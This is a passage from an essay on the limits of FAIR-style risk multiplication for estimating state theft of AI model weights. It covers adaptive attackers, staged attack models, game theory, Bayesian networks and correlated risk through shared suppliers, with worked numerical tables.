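The US Department of Homeland Security has used methods that calculate the risk of a terrorist attack as threat × vulnerability × consequence. FAIR similarly multiplies threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its terms, that the terms are subjective and ambiguous, and that the results are a poor guide to dividing a security budget. The objection about correlations applies in full to FAIR, though the one about ambiguity is weaker because FAIR defines its factors and gives each one a unit.

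Brown and Cox later argued that even well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers act on what they themselves know. In Brown and Cox's main example, terrorists can carry out attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender has the resources for either heavy protection against one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or light protection against both, which would cut each toll to 200,000.

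On these figures the terrorists should choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But the terrorists may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. If they learn that B would fail, they switch to A. If they can investigate both, they carry out one that works, choosing A when both would, or give up. The example's figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the terrorists can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
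|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender doesn't know which row applies, so Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the least bad worst case, which here is light protection against both. This results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the terrorists can learn nothing, but 198,000 fewer if they can learn everything.

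A developer faces a similar problem when it divides its budget between software defences and protection against bribery. A state service can buy the software the developer uses and test a newly discovered flaw on its own copy. It may also know that an engineer with access to the weights has large debts. The developer may not know about either the flaw or the debts.

In Brown and Cox's example, when the terrorists can investigate both attacks, they sometimes give up, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But all the remaining attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful one rises from 60% to 72%. These figures contradict Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest in this case. In FAIR terms, threat event frequency has fallen and loss event frequency has risen. If a developer notices fewer attempts by a state, its risk may not have fallen, because the state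 may have dropped only the attempts that would have failed.

Past data can mislead in a related way. Brown and Cox invent a record of two types of attack by elite and ordinary teams:

| Team | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works better for both kinds of team, and type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite teams have mostly used it. A defender who cannot tell the teams apart sees only that row and strengthens the defences against type A. If this persuades the elite teams to switch to type B, their success rate could rise from 50% to 91%. A developer who compares software intrusion with bribery in its own log of attempts could make the same mistake, and would have far fewer cases to work from.

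The defender's analysis can help the attacker. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and picks the middle one. Any ranking becomes wrong once the attacker has read it. An intelligence service that already has access to a developer's email might well find the developer's FAIR analysis there, so the developer should guard that document as carefully as a research secret.

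Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that nobody can take account of knowledge they do not have. Each side is partly right. An analyst who doesn't know whether attack B would work can still estimate a 40% chance that the terrorists will find it would not, and the table above uses that kind of probability. But it is a mistake to enter one fixed choice for an attacker who has yet to investigate. Brown and Cox accept that a decision tree can represent what the attacker might learn, so their argument is stronger against leaving out the attacker's decision than against using probabilities.

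They also say that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, and the counterexample disproves the claim that the product is always a sound guide, but it does not show how far wrong the product would be for a particular AI developer.

### Assuming a determined campaign

The simplest way to avoid guessing how often a state attacks is to assume that it does, and estimate only how likely the attack is to succeed. Risk managers treat earthquakes similarly. The National Research Council points out that nobody can predict when and where an earthquake will strike, so they concentrate on making buildings less vulnerable and helping communities recover. A developer can also make its systems less vulnerable, but it can't rely on recovery, because no recovery plan can retrieve stolen weights.

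This answers the objection about the number of attempts, but not the ones about timing and choice of route. Brown and Cox observe that the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" is ambiguous until the analyst specifies what makes the attacker go ahead. A usable scenario therefore has to state what the attacker is free to choose, as well as its resources. For example, the analyst could estimate the chance that an intelligence service with 100 people, $10 million and a year succeeds if it can choose its route and when to attack. A developer could hire testers with a smaller budget and the same freedom to choose.

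Without a frequency, the result can't be expressed as a yearly loss, but it can still help choose between two controls that make the theft harder, as long as the estimate for each control accounts for the attacker changing its route in response. The result omits any benefit from deterrence, which probably matters less for a determined state than for a criminal group.

### Splitting the campaign into stages

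An analyst can represent persistence more easily by dividing vulnerability into steps. A state attacker might have to enter the company's network, take over an account that can reach the weights, read the file and move it out. If each step has an illustrative 60% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, a single attempt has a 0.6^4 ≈ 13% chance of completing all four.

If the service gets three independent tries and every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of getting the weights is 34%. If it keeps what it has gained and can try each step three times, it completes a given step 93.6% of the time and all four 77% of the time. Finding an intruder after a failed step and removing it completely from the network therefore lowers the chance of theft from 77% to 34%. A single overall vulnerability figure would not show this difference.

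If the service can't complete one of the steps, the 77% is too high, for the same reason that the 67% was too high for five campaigns. But the analyst can now ask which step that might be.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, criticises some FAIR-style models for treating variables as independent or only weakly related even though later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones. The Open Group says in O-RT that FAIR's factor tree could in theory have any number of further layers, so an analyst can add the attack stages under vulnerability and keep the rest of the tree.

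### Predicting the attacker's response

Game theory goes further by making the attacker's choice part of the calculation. Cox recommends a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. A small invented example shows the difference for a developer with one budget to spend:

| Spending | Vulnerability to intrusion | Vulnerability to bribery | Vulnerability if the service picks the better route |
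|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All on software defences | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All on staff vetting | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Split between the two | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

An analyst who assumes that the service will keep using intrusion would spend the whole budget on software defences and expect vulnerability to fall to 0.10. The service would instead switch to bribery, and vulnerability would be 0.20. Splitting the budget would make it slightly lower, at 0.18.

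The calculation is easy here because there are only two routes and the service knows which is better. In 2010 the National Research Council judged that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity, and warned that their assumptions about attackers could be questionable. A game-theoretic model also needs the same uncertain vulnerability estimates as FAIR, but it adds a check on whether a proposed control would merely redirect the attacker. A developer can do that check with a short table.

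### FAIR as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and each variable has probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Wang, Neil and Fenton rebuilt and extended FAIR in this form in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2020). The state of the defences can then influence the number of attempts as well as vulnerability, which is enough to produce 0.425 instead of 0.3125 in the earlier example of weak and strong defences. The analyst can also enter new evidence, such as a failed campaign, and the network updates every related estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such a network for each of its scenarios, partly to make the assumptions visible. Peters and Eian point out that a network version of FAIR relaxes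 some of the method's restrictions but still depends on inputs that may be unavailable or hard to check. Every extra arrow also requires more probabilities. For weight theft, somebody would have to estimate how many more attempts a state makes when it sees a weak defence, with no record to base the estimate on.

### One flaw that opens several developers

AI developers may rely on the same cloud providers, chip makers, software and contractors. A state attacker that breaks into one such supplier could reach several developers at once. The intruders at Fireworks also went through a supplier, though they targeted one company.

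Take five developers that each have a 10% chance of losing their weights to a state this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five happen is one in 100,000. Now suppose that about half of each developer's risk comes from a shared supplier, which has a 5% chance of a flaw that would let the service into all five:

| | Independent thefts | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each developer | 10% | 10% |
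| Average number of thefts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one theft | 41% | 28% |
| Chance of all five | 0.001% | 5% |

None of the five companies would see a difference in its own FAIR analysis. A government that added the five analyses together would get the right average, but if it treated them as independent, it would understate the chance of losing everything by a factor of 5,000. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that applied versions of FAIR that assume independence can understate this kind of accumulation, as well as extreme losses.

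Thefts through a shared flaw may also come close together. Once one victim discovers the break-in, the supplier can fix the flaw for everyone, so an intelligence service that finds such a flaw has good reason to use it on all five developers quickly.

The shared supplier creates a budget problem too. If a theft costs each developer $2 billion, removing the supplier's flaw would save each of them about $95 million a year on average. None of them would pay $300 million for that alone, but together they would save about $470 million. Cox (2009), in *Improving Risk-Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, says that scoring systems can miss uncertainties that are correlated across targets and the effects of one party's risk on others. A joint analysis by the developers or a government analysis could include both.

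It is difficult to estimate how strongly the risks move together. Peters and Eian face the same problem among the machines inside one organisation. They explain that the analyst needs a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of affected machines. Even with a large dataset, they leave changing dependence between machines to future work. For five developers, it would be more realistic to start with a list of shared suppliers and a few scenarios in which one supplier fails.

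### What a different method would fix

Some of these problems come from FAIR's own rules. The percentile method can change an attacker's rating when the attacker has not changed, and it puts every serious state in the top few points of its scale. Under the standard, perceived vulnerability affects the probability of action, yet analysts must assume that the factors are independent. An analyst can fix these faults without giving up FAIR's definitions or its separation of frequency from loss. The National Research Council similarly considers threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable breakdown for thinking about terrorism risk, but calls their simple product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It says that analysts can in principle multiply the terms if they estimate each one conditional on the others, but that this does not capture feedback, where a choice that changes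 one factor then changes the rest.

The repair may matter less for the overall level of risk than the criticism suggests. The worked estimate gave an average of 0.35 thefts a year by the state, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 1.15. If the logarithms of attempts and vulnerability have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, then before any cap on vulnerability, the average rises to 0.46 and the range widens to between 0.02 and 1.7. With a correlation of −0.5, the average falls to 0.26 and the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.7. These changes are modest compared with the original range, whose top was almost 40 times its bottom. The repair matters more when a developer is choosing between controls, because an attacker who switches routes can cancel most of a control's benefit.

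Replacing FAIR with a game-theoretic model or a Bayesian network would not reveal what a foreign service knows, how many campaigns it has run unnoticed or which developer it will choose next, because those methods need that information as much as FAIR does. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never happened, according to the National Research Council. It recommended working on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem that people can test. The stages of a theft fit that description, because a developer can measure, without waiting for a real theft, how long a team of testers stays in its network before anyone notices and how often it gets back in after the security team removes it.
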